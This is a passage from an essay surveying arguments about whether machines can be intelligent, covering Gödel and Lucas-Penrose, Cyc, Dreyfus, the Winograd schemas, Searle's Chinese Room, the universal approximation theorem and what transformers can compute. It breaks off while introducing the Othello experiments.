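Keller's *Artificial, But Not Intelligent* (2023) uses diagonalisation to argue that current AI will never become generally intelligent. A learning algorithm turns training data into a program. We can number all the possible sets of training data, so the learning algorithm in effect lists programs, and diagonalisation yields a computable function that is missing from the list. Every learning algorithm therefore has "systematic blind spots". Keller defines general intelligence as the ability to discover any computable regularity in any data, and concludes that algorithms can't have it.

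The mathematics is right, provided the learned programs always give an answer. But the definition is very demanding. A short program can produce digits that look random to everyone, and people who fail to see the pattern don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. The two usual definitions, achieving goals in a wide range of environments and learning new tasks efficiently, are much less demanding. Both are matters of degree, and a learner with blind spots could do very well at either.

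Probably no human would pass Keller's test. If a person's predictions are computable, the theorem applies, and there is a computable sequence that the person would never learn. If they aren't computable, the theorem doesn't apply, but the person could still fail. Keller thinks that people go beyond algorithms, because they do mathematics and write programs, and no general algorithm exists for either. But people don't have a general method for either. They solve some problems and get stuck on others, which programs can also do. Keller would need a task at which people always succeed and every algorithm sometimes fails.

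Surprisingly, Keller thinks engineers could build an artificial general intelligence, and it might even be simple. They would let a physical process outside the algorithm's control trigger changes to the algorithm, somewhat as mutations change organisms. He concedes that the result would be slow and make mistakes, like people. It isn't clear how the physical process would help. If it is random with computable probabilities, Legg's result about chance applies to it. And if a general intelligence may make mistakes, it seems unfair to disqualify learning algorithms for having blind spots.

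### Gödel's theorem and the argument of Lucas and Penrose

The most famous mathematical argument against machine minds relies on an incompleteness theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a machine could check any proof and list every theorem. A formal system is consistent if no statement can be both proved and disproved in it.

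Gödel's proof used a sentence about numbers, but a program makes the idea easier to see. Let F be any formal system that covers basic arithmetic. We can write a program that goes through all the proofs in F and halts only if it finds a proof that this same program never halts. This is possible because a program can contain a description of itself. If F has such a proof, the program will find it and halt. But then F also has a proof that the program halts, because the steps of its run can be written out as a proof in F, so F is inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no such proof, and the program never halts. The statement "This program never halts", which we can call G, is then true but not provable in F.

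Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The reasoning in the last paragraph is simple enough to carry out inside F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that F is consistent, it could prove G, which we know it can't.

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961) argued that this makes minds essentially different from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). It runs roughly as follows:

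1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly the mathematical statements that a human mind can prove.
2. The statements that the machine can prove are the theorems of some formal system F.
3. F is consistent.
4. So there is a true statement G that F, and therefore the machine, can't prove.
5. A human can see that G is true.
6. So the human can prove something that the machine can't, which contradicts step 1. This holds for any machine, so no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

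According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Penrose went on to argue that consciousness must arise from quantum processes and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics.

### Whether the human knows that G is true

Turing had already touched on a weakness in step 3. In 1951, in a passage that Rapaport quotes, he granted that every machine will fail to answer some questions that a mathematician could answer. But he added that mathematicians make mistakes, and that this danger is inseparable from their power to hit on an entirely new method. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems. A machine that matched a real mathematician, including the mistakes, would sometimes contradict itself, so the theorem wouldn't apply to what it asserts. Its hardware could still work perfectly, just as a weather program can do all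 its arithmetic correctly and still produce a wrong forecast.

Defenders of the argument can reply that they mean an ideal mathematician, who has unlimited time and never asserts a falsehood. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, reads the argument this way and asks only whether the mathematical output of an idealised human mind could match that of some Turing machine. This reading makes step 3 defensible but step 5 harder to defend.

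Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To go further than the machine, the human has to know that F is consistent. Putnam made this reply in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared, to a similar argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Paul Benacerraf wrote an influential criticism of Lucas in 1967. The logician Solomon Feferman, another critic of the argument, reviewed Penrose's second book on the subject in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* (1995).

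People can plausibly know that simple systems, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, are consistent. But F has to contain everything a human mind could ever prove, and it might be so complicated that nobody could tell whether it was consistent.

Koellner gives an example of how hard it can be to tell whether a system is consistent. Adding the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture connected with the prime numbers, to the usual axioms of arithmetic produces a system that is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. So anyone who could tell whether any given system is consistent could settle the Riemann hypothesis, along with every other problem of the same logical form. No Turing machine can do this, so if Lucas and Penrose said that the ideal mind can, they would be assuming what they set out to prove.

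### Gödel's either-or conclusion

Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve, or both.

Suppose the ideal mind is equivalent to some machine, and that everything it can prove is true. By the incompleteness theorem, there is then some mathematical truth that the machine, and therefore the mind, can never prove. Gödel believed that the mind does surpass every machine, but he didn't think he could prove it. He also thought that if the mind were a machine unable to understand its own workings fully, it would mistake this inability for its own "boundlessness or inexhaustibility".

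Koellner makes the discussion precise with a formal theory of three notions: what a given machine can prove, what an ideal mind can prove, and what is true. He is generous to Lucas and Penrose in assuming that the ideal mind knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. In this theory one can prove Gödel's either-or conclusion, and also that the ideal mind could not know itself to be equivalent to any particular machine.

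But William Reinhardt proved that the theory is consistent with the ideal mind being a machine, and Timothy Carlson proved that it is even consistent with the mind knowing that it is a machine, though the mind can't know which one. Similarly, someone can know that some ticket will win a lottery without knowing which ticket. Koellner suspects that people may have thought they had a proof that minds aren't machines because they confused knowing that the mind is some machine with knowing which machine it is. His theory seems to include every assumption that Lucas and the early Penrose made, so they would need new assumptions or a different framework.

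### Penrose's second argument

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to give a new argument that would not need independent evidence that the formal system F is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, noted that most readers had ignored this argument, the book's second, although he found it much more interesting than the first.

A mathematician supposes, for the sake of argument, that she is the system F, meaning that F captures everything she can prove. She trusts her own reasoning, so she concludes that everything F proves is true. On that supposition, everything proved by the larger system F′, formed by adding "I am F" to F's axioms, is also true. She infers that F′ is consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true and F′ can't prove it. But she has proved that sentence using only her own reasoning and the supposition that she is F, and F′ should contain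 everything she can prove that way, so the supposition leads to a contradiction and she isn't F.

But she is reasoning about whether her own claims about truth and proof are true. Plausible-looking principles about truth and proof can lead to contradictions on their own, much as "this sentence is false" does. If hers do, the contradiction doesn't show that she isn't a machine.

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner builds a theory that can handle claims of this sort and shows that Penrose's argument is invalid in it. The theory can neither prove nor refute either half of Gödel's either-or conclusion, and Koellner gives reasons to think that other plausible theories of truth would do no better. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* proves that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. It also describes a theory in which Penrose's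 overall strategy works, but only because of what the paper's abstract calls a "pathological feature".

### Recent versions and the missing proof

The argument still appears in lists of objections to machine minds. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), for example, includes it among the objections that would put consciousness beyond any Turing machine. In the paper's account, people with insight can intuit that many formal systems are consistent, although those systems can't prove their own consistency. That may well be true, but the argument works only if people know that the one system equivalent to their own reasoning is consistent.

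*Provability of Consistency* (2026) offers a different reply to Lucas and Penrose. It claims that Gödel's formal statement of consistency is stronger than it needs to be, and that arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a sense closer to what the mathematician David Hilbert had in mind. If so, machines can verify that their actual proofs are free of contradiction. The paper grants that a machine still can't prove Gödel's stronger statement. A follower of Lucas could say that people know that statement is true, but would again have to explain how they know.

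Other researchers apply the same theorems to AI without trying to separate human reasoning from that of AI systems. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), for example, discusses the results of Gödel and Turing but explicitly disclaims that aim.

Rapaport thinks that only a mathematical proof could show that cognition is uncomputable, since computability is a mathematical notion. Failing to find the right program wouldn't prove it. The proof would have to resemble the one for the halting problem and concern something essential to cognition. None of the many attempts has won general acceptance, and he reports that most logicians think Lucas and Penrose are wrong. He allows that conscious experience might be an exception. He also notes that AI researchers don't need to show that the brain is a computer, or that mathematicians' intuition works by computation, as long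 as a computer can get the same results in some other way.

He adds that a proof that cognition is uncomputable may be impossible, because "cognition" is a vague, everyday notion and a proof needs an exact one. This makes the lack of a proof weaker evidence that cognition is computable. If no proof is possible, nobody will have found one whether or not cognition is computable.

Rapaport's conclusion that there is no reason to think AI won't succeed is also too quick. Even if cognition is computable, the right program might be too hard for anyone to find, or too slow to run.

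## Programs written by hand and the objections to them, from 1956

For about thirty years, most AI researchers tried to write the right program by hand. They picked a task that seemed to need intelligence, asked how people do it, and turned the answer into symbols and rules. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw made this much easier with list processing, which lets a program build and rearrange structures of symbols while it runs. Critics objected that people can't write down most of what they know. The philosopher John Searle later argued that even if people could write it all down, a program would understand none of it.

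### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon (1975) set out the theory behind this work in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. A physical symbol system is a machine that joins symbols, which are physical patterns, into expressions. It also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression *designates* an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. In a warehouse program, for example, "shelf 12" designates a shelf if the program can use the expression to send a trolley there. Some expressions designate the system's own processes, and the system *interprets* such an expression by carrying out the process.

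Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough system of this kind to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent, including a person, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "General" means that the system's intelligence has the same scope as human action, so it behaves in a way that suits its ends in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

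Newell and Simon said the hypothesis could be false and that only evidence could settle it. They pointed to programs that played games, solved puzzles and interpreted scenes, and to symbolic models of how people solve problems. They also thought no rival theory was specific enough to compete.

The claim of sufficiency is weaker than it looks. Wikipedia's *Physical symbol system* quotes David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who say that if signals of any kind count as symbols, sufficiency is "a given" for anyone who isn't a dualist or a mystic, because symbol systems are universal machines. They assume that intelligent behaviour is computable, which doesn't follow from the Church-Turing thesis. The claim of necessity is riskier, because it would be false if a system could be generally intelligent without containing anything like "shelf 12".

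By 1975, researchers had written scores of programs for separate tasks, if not hundreds. Newell and Simon did not think that general intelligence was a collection of such programs, and they thought it would be "surprising and unappealing" if the programs had nothing in common except symbols. They wanted mechanisms that worked across tasks, and had built a program with Shaw to look for some.

### How the General Problem Solver worked

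Their General Problem Solver, or GPS, dates from 1957. University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* lists what it needed for each kind of problem:

- a set of possible states, including a start and a goal, and operators that change one state into another
- a procedure for finding differences between two states
- a table that connects each kind of difference with operators that may reduce it

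GPS compared its current state with the goal, picked a difference, and looked up an operator that might reduce it. If the operator didn't apply to the current state, GPS set a subgoal of reaching a state where it did.

*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* gives part of a run on a small logic problem. The program, GPS, had to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R" using only its rules for rewriting expressions. If R stands for "it is raining", P for "Paul is at home" and Q for "Quinn is at home", the first expression means that it is raining and that Quinn is at home if Paul isn't. The second expression has the same meaning.

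| Current expression | Difference from the goal | Operator that GPS applies |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P then Q) | the main parts are in the wrong order | swap the two sides of "and" |
| (if not P then Q) and R | the left part has "if" where the goal has "or" | replace "if not P then Q" with "P or Q" |
| (P or Q) and R | the left part is in the wrong order | swap the two sides of "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | none | stop |

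In the second row, GPS first tried a different operator, which converts between "or" and "and". The left part had neither, so GPS would have had to change it before applying the operator. GPS rated this change as no easier than its current subgoal, so it tried the next operator.

The method is not specific to logic. With other states, operators and differences, GPS could work on a puzzle about ferrying people across a river. But a person had to supply these, and so had already decided what mattered in the problem. Newell and Simon admitted that the question of how a system could set up a problem for itself was still "very much on the frontier" of research.

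### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

People can often decide in advance what matters in a narrow task. American Scientist gives the example of XCON, a program by John McDermott that configured computer equipment to match customers' orders. By 1986 it was saving its owner an estimated $25 million a year. XCON was an expert system, a program that applies rules programmers collect by interviewing experts. But early expert systems in medicine made mistakes that no doctor would make, which researchers blamed on a lack of common sense.

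In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, the most direct attempt to reach common sense by adding entries. His staff wrote the entries, which were facts and rules, in a formal language similar to mathematical logic. They sorted them into contexts, so that vampires could exist in the context of a novel but not in that of a hospital. A separate program, the inference engine, drew conclusions from the entries.

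The entries could therefore yield answers that nobody had entered. Suppose, to invent an example, that the entries include "Napoleon died in 1821" and "dead people don't buy things". The system can then work out that Napoleon didn't buy a car in 1900. The second entry also lets it draw the same conclusion about anyone recorded as having died before 1900, so a single new rule can add millions of answers.

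According to *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, Cyc had 25 million entries after 40 years, or about 1,700 a day on average. Cyc could combine them in long chains of reasoning and show each step, so in 2023 Lenat and Gary Marcus still recommended pairing it with language models. But Cyc did not produce the general common sense that Lenat had hoped for. Peter Denning and Ted Lewis wrote in 2019 that it had never made an expert system behave like a human.

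Denning concludes that much of what makes people experts can't be stated in propositions. Cyc's record fits that conclusion, but it may also be that 25 million entries were too few, or that the inference engine couldn't find the right ones in time. The record is still strong evidence against the idea that common sense is a list a determined team could finish.

### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted trouble of this kind in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought AI researchers were wrong to assume that people act skilfully by following rules, even unconscious ones. He and his brother Stuart later gave the example of a learner driver, who changes gear at a speed the instructor has specified. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking about the speed. If we ask experienced drivers for their rules, they give us the ones they learned as beginners,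 so a program that follows those rules will drive like a beginner.

Dreyfus also made an argument about relevance. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at the horse's age, past results and jockey. But it could also matter that the horse is allergic to a weed growing near the track, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. People can see that such a fact is relevant when they come across it. A program needs a rule for recognizing that it is relevant, and because that rule has exceptions, the program needs further rules about when to apply it, and so on. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they have bodies and needs and live in a culture, so they are already in a situation where some things matter to them.

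The frame problem is a technical form of this difficulty. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969, while trying to represent actions in logic. Suppose a robot is given the facts that a cup is blue and on the table, and a rule that moving a cup to the shelf puts it on the shelf. After the move, the robot can prove that the cup is on the shelf but not that it is still blue, because the rule doesn't mention colour. A programmer can add a rule that moving things doesn't change their colour, but with 100 actions and 500 properties there are 50,000 pairs to consider.

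Logicians have mostly solved this version of the problem. In 1991, for instance, Raymond Reiter showed how to write one statement for each property, listing everything that changes it, and to treat the property as unchanged otherwise. But somebody still has to make the lists, and outside a toy world they have no obvious end. For example, moving a cup usually doesn't affect the carpet, but it can if the cup is full and the robot spills it.

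Daniel Dennett illustrated the wider problem in 1984 with a story about robots that have to rescue their spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The first robot pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The second stops to deduce the consequences of each action, and the bomb goes off while it is proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The designers then teach a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences. It sits outside the room, finding thousands of them and ignoring each one, until the bomb goes off.

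Dreyfus's argument is strong against programs like Cyc, which have to find the relevant entry before they can use it, but weaker against a machine that doesn't store its skill as rules. Dreyfus recognised this when neural networks became popular again, but he doubted that a network would generalise from examples as people do unless it had something like a human body and human needs.

### Fjelland and Denning on tacit knowledge

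The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland revived the argument in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020). He accepted that neural networks had made progress on particular tasks without explicit rules, but thought this had brought general intelligence hardly any closer. He gave the same reason as Dreyfus, that computers "are not in the world". They don't grow up, belong to a culture or act among other people, and Fjelland held that nothing can acquire human-like intelligence without doing these things.

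Denning (2026), in *Turing's Mistake*, builds his case on tacit knowledge, which is what people know but can't put into words. The publisher's announcement lists five kinds that he says machine learning can't capture:

- common sense
- everyday dealings with other people and with the environment
- feelings and perceptions
- skills of performance, such as playing the violin
- social and historical culture

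Denning's representation problem comes from tacit knowledge, which he thinks is hard to encode because nobody can explain how people hold it or what to measure in their bodies to find it. He adds that context makes the problem worse, because each assumption behind a conversation rests on earlier conversations, which had their own contexts.

The weak step in the argument is the inference that nobody can encode a skill if nobody can put it into words. A sound recording encodes a violinist's performance in great detail, though no one could describe that detail in words. The recording can't play a new piece, but a network trained on examples can often handle new cases without its trainer ever having to explain the skill.

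Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who made tacit knowledge famous, used face recognition as a leading example. People can pick out a friend's face from a thousand others but can't say how. Denning and Lewis themselves used face recognition to explain what neural networks learn. They complained that the networks were fragile and inscrutable, but did not say that faces could not be encoded.

Denning also says that neural networks will develop their own tacit knowledge, which people won't be able to understand. If so, machines can have tacit knowledge. He can still say that it differs from ours, and he thinks a robot violinist could never grasp how the music feels to the player or the audience. But that objection is about experience, and it doesn't rule out a robot playing well.

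### The Winograd schemas as a test

A good test of Denning's view would be a task that seems to need common sense, that everybody can do, and that nobody can reduce to rules. Hector Levesque proposed one in 2010. Here is his best-known example, in its two versions:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

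"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Readers see this at once, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after an example that the computer scientist Terry Winograd published in 1972.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains how the test's design was meant to prevent cheating. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A crude rule such as "pick the most recent noun" gives the same answer for both versions, so its expected score is only 50%. Levesque also excluded pairs that word associations would give away. For example, "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is unsuitable because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. These conditions made schemas hard to write, and Ernest Davis,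 who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour.

Some people were unimpressed by the challenge from the start. Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that it would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and do nothing to solve the problem of understanding.

The only contest took place in 2016. Six programs attempted 60 similar pronoun problems taken from existing texts, and the best scored 58%. Most of the others relied on knowledge written in by their programmers, who had included only what the published examples required, and these programs did no better than chance on the new problems. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance score on the original schemas was 57.1%, in 2018.

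Then language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, came close to human scores within a year. Kocijan and colleagues report scores of 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November on a standard set of 273 sentences, on which people score around 95%. Researchers had given these models extra training on similar problems, but had not written entries by hand about things like trophies and suitcases.

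The models may have scored well only by exploiting flaws in the test. Researchers found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would average about 57%, so this flaw can't explain a score of 90%. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found subtler flaws, including lenient scoring and leaks from the training data, and the models they tested did much worse after corrections. They tested only models trained on labelled examples, so their results don't cover later models that had no such training.

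Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom created or promoted the challenge, concede that Hofstadter was right. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to solve the schemas because people seem to use it, and they now call this a mistake. Hofstadter made his prediction eight years before the models succeeded, whereas critics of AI often decide that a task never needed intelligence only after a machine can do it, which makes their position hard to test.

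Still, the result counts against the claim that machines can't acquire tacit knowledge. Readers can't fully state what they use to resolve these pronouns, and Cyc's method had not supplied it. The models acquired something that resolves the pronouns in most of the sentences, though it may be narrower than what people have. Kocijan and colleagues point out that a model might use the fact that large things don't fit in small ones when it interprets a pronoun, but fail to use it when planning how to pack a box. The schemas also barely cover crafts such as knitting, or what people believe about each other's beliefs, and they don't test physical skill.

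Kocijan and colleagues suggested harder tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both routinely, though not always reliably. The paper's 2022 examples of nonsense from AI systems are therefore an outdated guide to what learned systems can do. Hofstadter's worry about understanding is harder to answer with test scores.

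### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) turns that worry into an argument. Searle disputed the claim that programs such as Roger Schank's, which answered questions about simple stories, really understood the stories. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program would answer no, although the story doesn't mention whether he did.

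Searle imagined himself doing the computer's work. He is in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, and can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules, and passes out other symbols. The rules are so good that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument then runs as follows:

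1. Searle in the room is running the program.
2. He doesn't understand Chinese, or even know that the symbols are a story and questions.
3. So a program can run, and give perfect answers, without producing understanding in whatever runs it.
4. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that Searle lacks.
5. So the computer doesn't understand Chinese just by running the program.

Searle grants for the sake of argument that a machine can perform as well as his opponents want. If we added rulebooks for medicine, law and every other subject people can discuss in writing, he would still say that the man in the room understands none of it. Because his argument doesn't imply that a machine will fail at any task, a machine's success at a new task is not evidence against it.

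According to the *systems reply*, Searle doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the symbols and his notes, and the whole system might understand it. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

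This answer is less decisive than it sounds. Suppose someone follows the parity checker's table from memory, with unfamiliar squiggles in place of 0 and 1. They will check parity correctly without knowing it. A process in a person's head can therefore have an ability that the person doesn't know about. Searle would say that understanding is more than an ability, and he may be right. But his memorised rulebook still doesn't refute the systems reply, which is consistent with Searle himself not understanding. He needs a reason to think that nothing else in his head understands either, and he mostly relies on that possibility seeming absurd.

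According to the *robot reply*, the symbols lack meaning because the room has no contact with what they stand for. If we put the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for "hamburger" could be connected to hamburgers. Searle replied that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that symbol manipulation isn't enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from a camera, and some of those he passes out move the arms, but to him they are all meaningless shapes.

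By Newell and Simon's definition, though, the robot's symbols do designate things, since the robot can use them to find a hamburger and pick it up. Searle's argument doesn't rule out that kind of meaning. He asks whether anyone in the robot knows what a hamburger is. The robot reply at least gives a reason to look for the answer in the robot's connections to its surroundings instead of in the man with the rulebook.

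### Simulating a mind and having one

Searle compared a simulated mind to a simulated storm, which doesn't make anyone wet. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026), who works at Google DeepMind but notes that the views are his own, tries to give this comparison a firmer basis. He defines *simulating* a process as manipulating physical tokens so that they keep track of it, and *instantiating* it as reproducing the physical process itself. For example, a graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis perfectly without producing any glucose.

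The comparison can't settle the matter alone, because some simulations do produce the real thing. A program that simulates a clerk putting names in order really puts them in order. We need to know whether a mind is more like glucose or more like sorting, and Lerchner offers an argument that it must be like glucose:

1. Physical processes are continuous. One counts as a computation only when somebody divides its states into a finite set of symbols and assigns them meanings.
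2. Only a being that already has experiences can do this. Lerchner calls such a being a "mapmaker".
3. So computation depends on experience, and no amount of computation can produce experience.

He supports the first step by pointing out that the same sequence of voltages could stand for a melody or for share prices, much as one pattern of bits can stand for a letter or a number.

That is true of what the voltages *mean*, but it is less clear that a person has to divide them into symbols. A transistor in a digital chip responds in nearly the same way to slightly different voltages, so the chip itself filters out small differences. Lerchner accepts that physical systems settle into stable states without anyone's help, but he denies that these states are symbols until a mapmaker treats them as such. Someone who thinks the mind depends on how the brain's parts affect each other can accept his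 definition of "symbol", because those effects are physical, and a computer's parts also affect each other whether or not anyone interprets the results.

Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches only because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because something hurts. One could say the same of a neuron, which fires because charged particles move. He would answer that pain in a living creature *is* a physical process with effects. But his opponents can agree, and add that the process might also occur in a suitably organised machine. Lerchner allows that a machine might be conscious because of its physical makeup, but not because of its program. Yet loading a different program changes which of a chip's voltages affect which others, so it isn't obvious that the program can be separated from the physical makeup as neatly as his argument requires. *Computation Enables Action*, a reply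 on the forum LessWrong, also rejects his claim that a program could not make a machine conscious, but does not claim that anyone has yet built a conscious system.

He follows Searle on robots. He agrees that cameras and arms can connect a machine's symbols to things in the world, but says this doesn't make the machine experience them, just as connecting a weather model to live sensors doesn't turn it into the atmosphere.

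Lerchner doesn't think any of this limits what machines can do. He expects artificial general intelligence to be a "highly sophisticated, non-sentient tool", and he describes its agency as simulated. The word "simulated" raises the sorting problem again. If a program simulates someone planning a route and sends a real van along it, the van arrives, and it isn't clear what the planning lacks except, perhaps, the experience of doing it.

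## Functions learned from data and the limits claimed for them, from 1989

Nobody managed to write down all the common sense that Cyc needed, but a neural network can be trained on examples instead. A training procedure adjusts the network's stored numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. People have claimed more than the mathematics supports, both for and against this method. Some have taken a theorem from 1989 to mean that a network can learn to do almost anything this way, while some critics claim to have shown that learning from data can never produce general intelligence.

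### Training a network and running it

The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. Suppose w starts at 1 and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the output 6. The network outputs 2, which is 4 too low, so its squared error is 16.

The usual training method is gradient descent. It calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Here the rate of change is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so the error falls as w rises. If we multiply this rate by a step size of 0.05, w goes up by 0.8. The next steps work in the same way:

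| Step | w | Output for input 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 5.14 | 0.75 |

The weight approaches 3, and from then on the network triples whatever number it receives.

Learning to triple a number from an example involves two algorithms. The training algorithm measures errors and changes a weight, and the running algorithm multiplies an input by that weight and leaves the weight unchanged. People wrote both algorithms, but the rule "triple the input" came from the example. A large language model works the same way with billions of weights, and its trainers often find out what it can do only by trying it.

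Samuel chose the features that his checkers program weighed. A network with several layers can learn its features too, so its trainers specify even less of what it does. As with AlphaZero, learning doesn't change the machine's basic operation. "It only executes algorithms" is true of both a trained network and a sorting program, but it reveals little about what either can do.

### The universal approximation theorem

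In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that even a simple kind of network can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function. The network has a single layer of units between its input and its output. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant, and puts the result through a fixed curve σ. The network then adds up the units' results, each with a further weight. For a single input x, it computes

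g(x) = c₁σ(a₁x + b₁) + c₂σ(a₂x + b₂) + … + cₖσ(aₖx + bₖ).

According to the theorem, for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded range of inputs and any tolerance ε greater than 0, some number of units k and some choice of weights keep g(x) within ε of f(x) over the whole range. The same holds for functions with many inputs. The original proofs used S-shaped curves for σ, and a later version covers every continuous σ that isn't a polynomial.

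A unit with an S-shaped curve and a very large weight acts almost like a switch, off below a certain input and on above it. Adding many such units together makes a staircase, and we can set the height of each step to approximate a function. For x² between 0 and 1, twenty equally wide steps can keep the error below 0.05, and a hundred can keep it below 0.01.

With ten inputs, though, dividing each range into a hundred parts gives 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ cells. Like the lookup table for ten-word remarks, such a network exists in theory, but nobody could build it.

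Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, both think that artificial general intelligence is impossible. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they point out three limits of the theorem. It proves that good weights exist, but not that training on a finite set of examples will find them. It covers only a bounded range of inputs. It also assumes that there is a fixed function to approximate, so it doesn't help if the right outputs keep changing.

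The staircase shows how much the range matters. For an input of 2, all its switches are on and it outputs about 0.95, the height of the top stair, but 2² is 4.

Landgrebe and Smith are right about all three limits, and the theorem isn't evidence that networks will become intelligent. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that they will fail. The tripling network was trained only on the input 2, yet it would still give the right answer for 5 if the task was tripling, because its form happens to suit that task. How well a network does outside its training examples depends on which function it has learned, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

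### What a transformer can compute

Most language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, the computation for each token can use information from the tokens before it. One pass through all the layers produces a probability for each possible next token.

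William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer can carry out only a narrow class of computations in a single pass, assuming that the numbers inside it have limited precision, as they do in practice. A shallow circuit can do all of these computations using gates that each count how many of their inputs are on and compare the count with a threshold. The circuit's depth stays the same however long the input is, though its width can grow.

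Suppose five people, A to E, sit in a row and repeatedly swap seats in pairs:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| none | A B C D E |
| seats 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| seats 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| seats 1 and 2 | B C E D A |

A child could follow a list of a thousand swaps by keeping track of the order. A transformer working in a single pass has a fixed number of layers, however long the list is. Combining neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then combining those rearrangements in pairs, and so on, reduces the number of steps, but a thousand swaps still take ten rounds and a million take twenty. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do the task in one pass for lists of every length.

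The limit mostly disappears when the transformer writes out intermediate steps, because each new pass can read what earlier passes wrote. In the seating task, it can write down the new order after every swap. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that if the number of steps can grow in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, such as the parity checker. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. In 2025 they found that a transformer whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length can do the seating task without writing anything down.

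Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that adding an external memory can make a language model universal, meaning able to run any algorithm. He connected one of Google's models to a memory it could read and write, and prompted the model to carry out the rules of a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, without changing any of its weights. A year later, he and two colleagues achieved the same result without the external memory by prompting a newer Google model to apply 2,027 simple rewriting rules to its own growing output.

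Even a tiny machine can be universal, as Rogozhin's shows, so universality is less impressive than it sounds. But these results do refute the quick argument that language models can never do a certain computation because a single pass is too shallow for it. Current models routinely write out long chains of steps before they answer. The results don't settle whether training will find weights that use those steps well.

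### The Othello experiments

Language models are trained to predict the next token, and critics often say that is all they do, but the training task doesn't settle what the training puts inside the model. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in a paper first posted in 2022, using the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the player turns the trapped discs over. A move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc, so finding the legal moves requires knowing whose discs are where.

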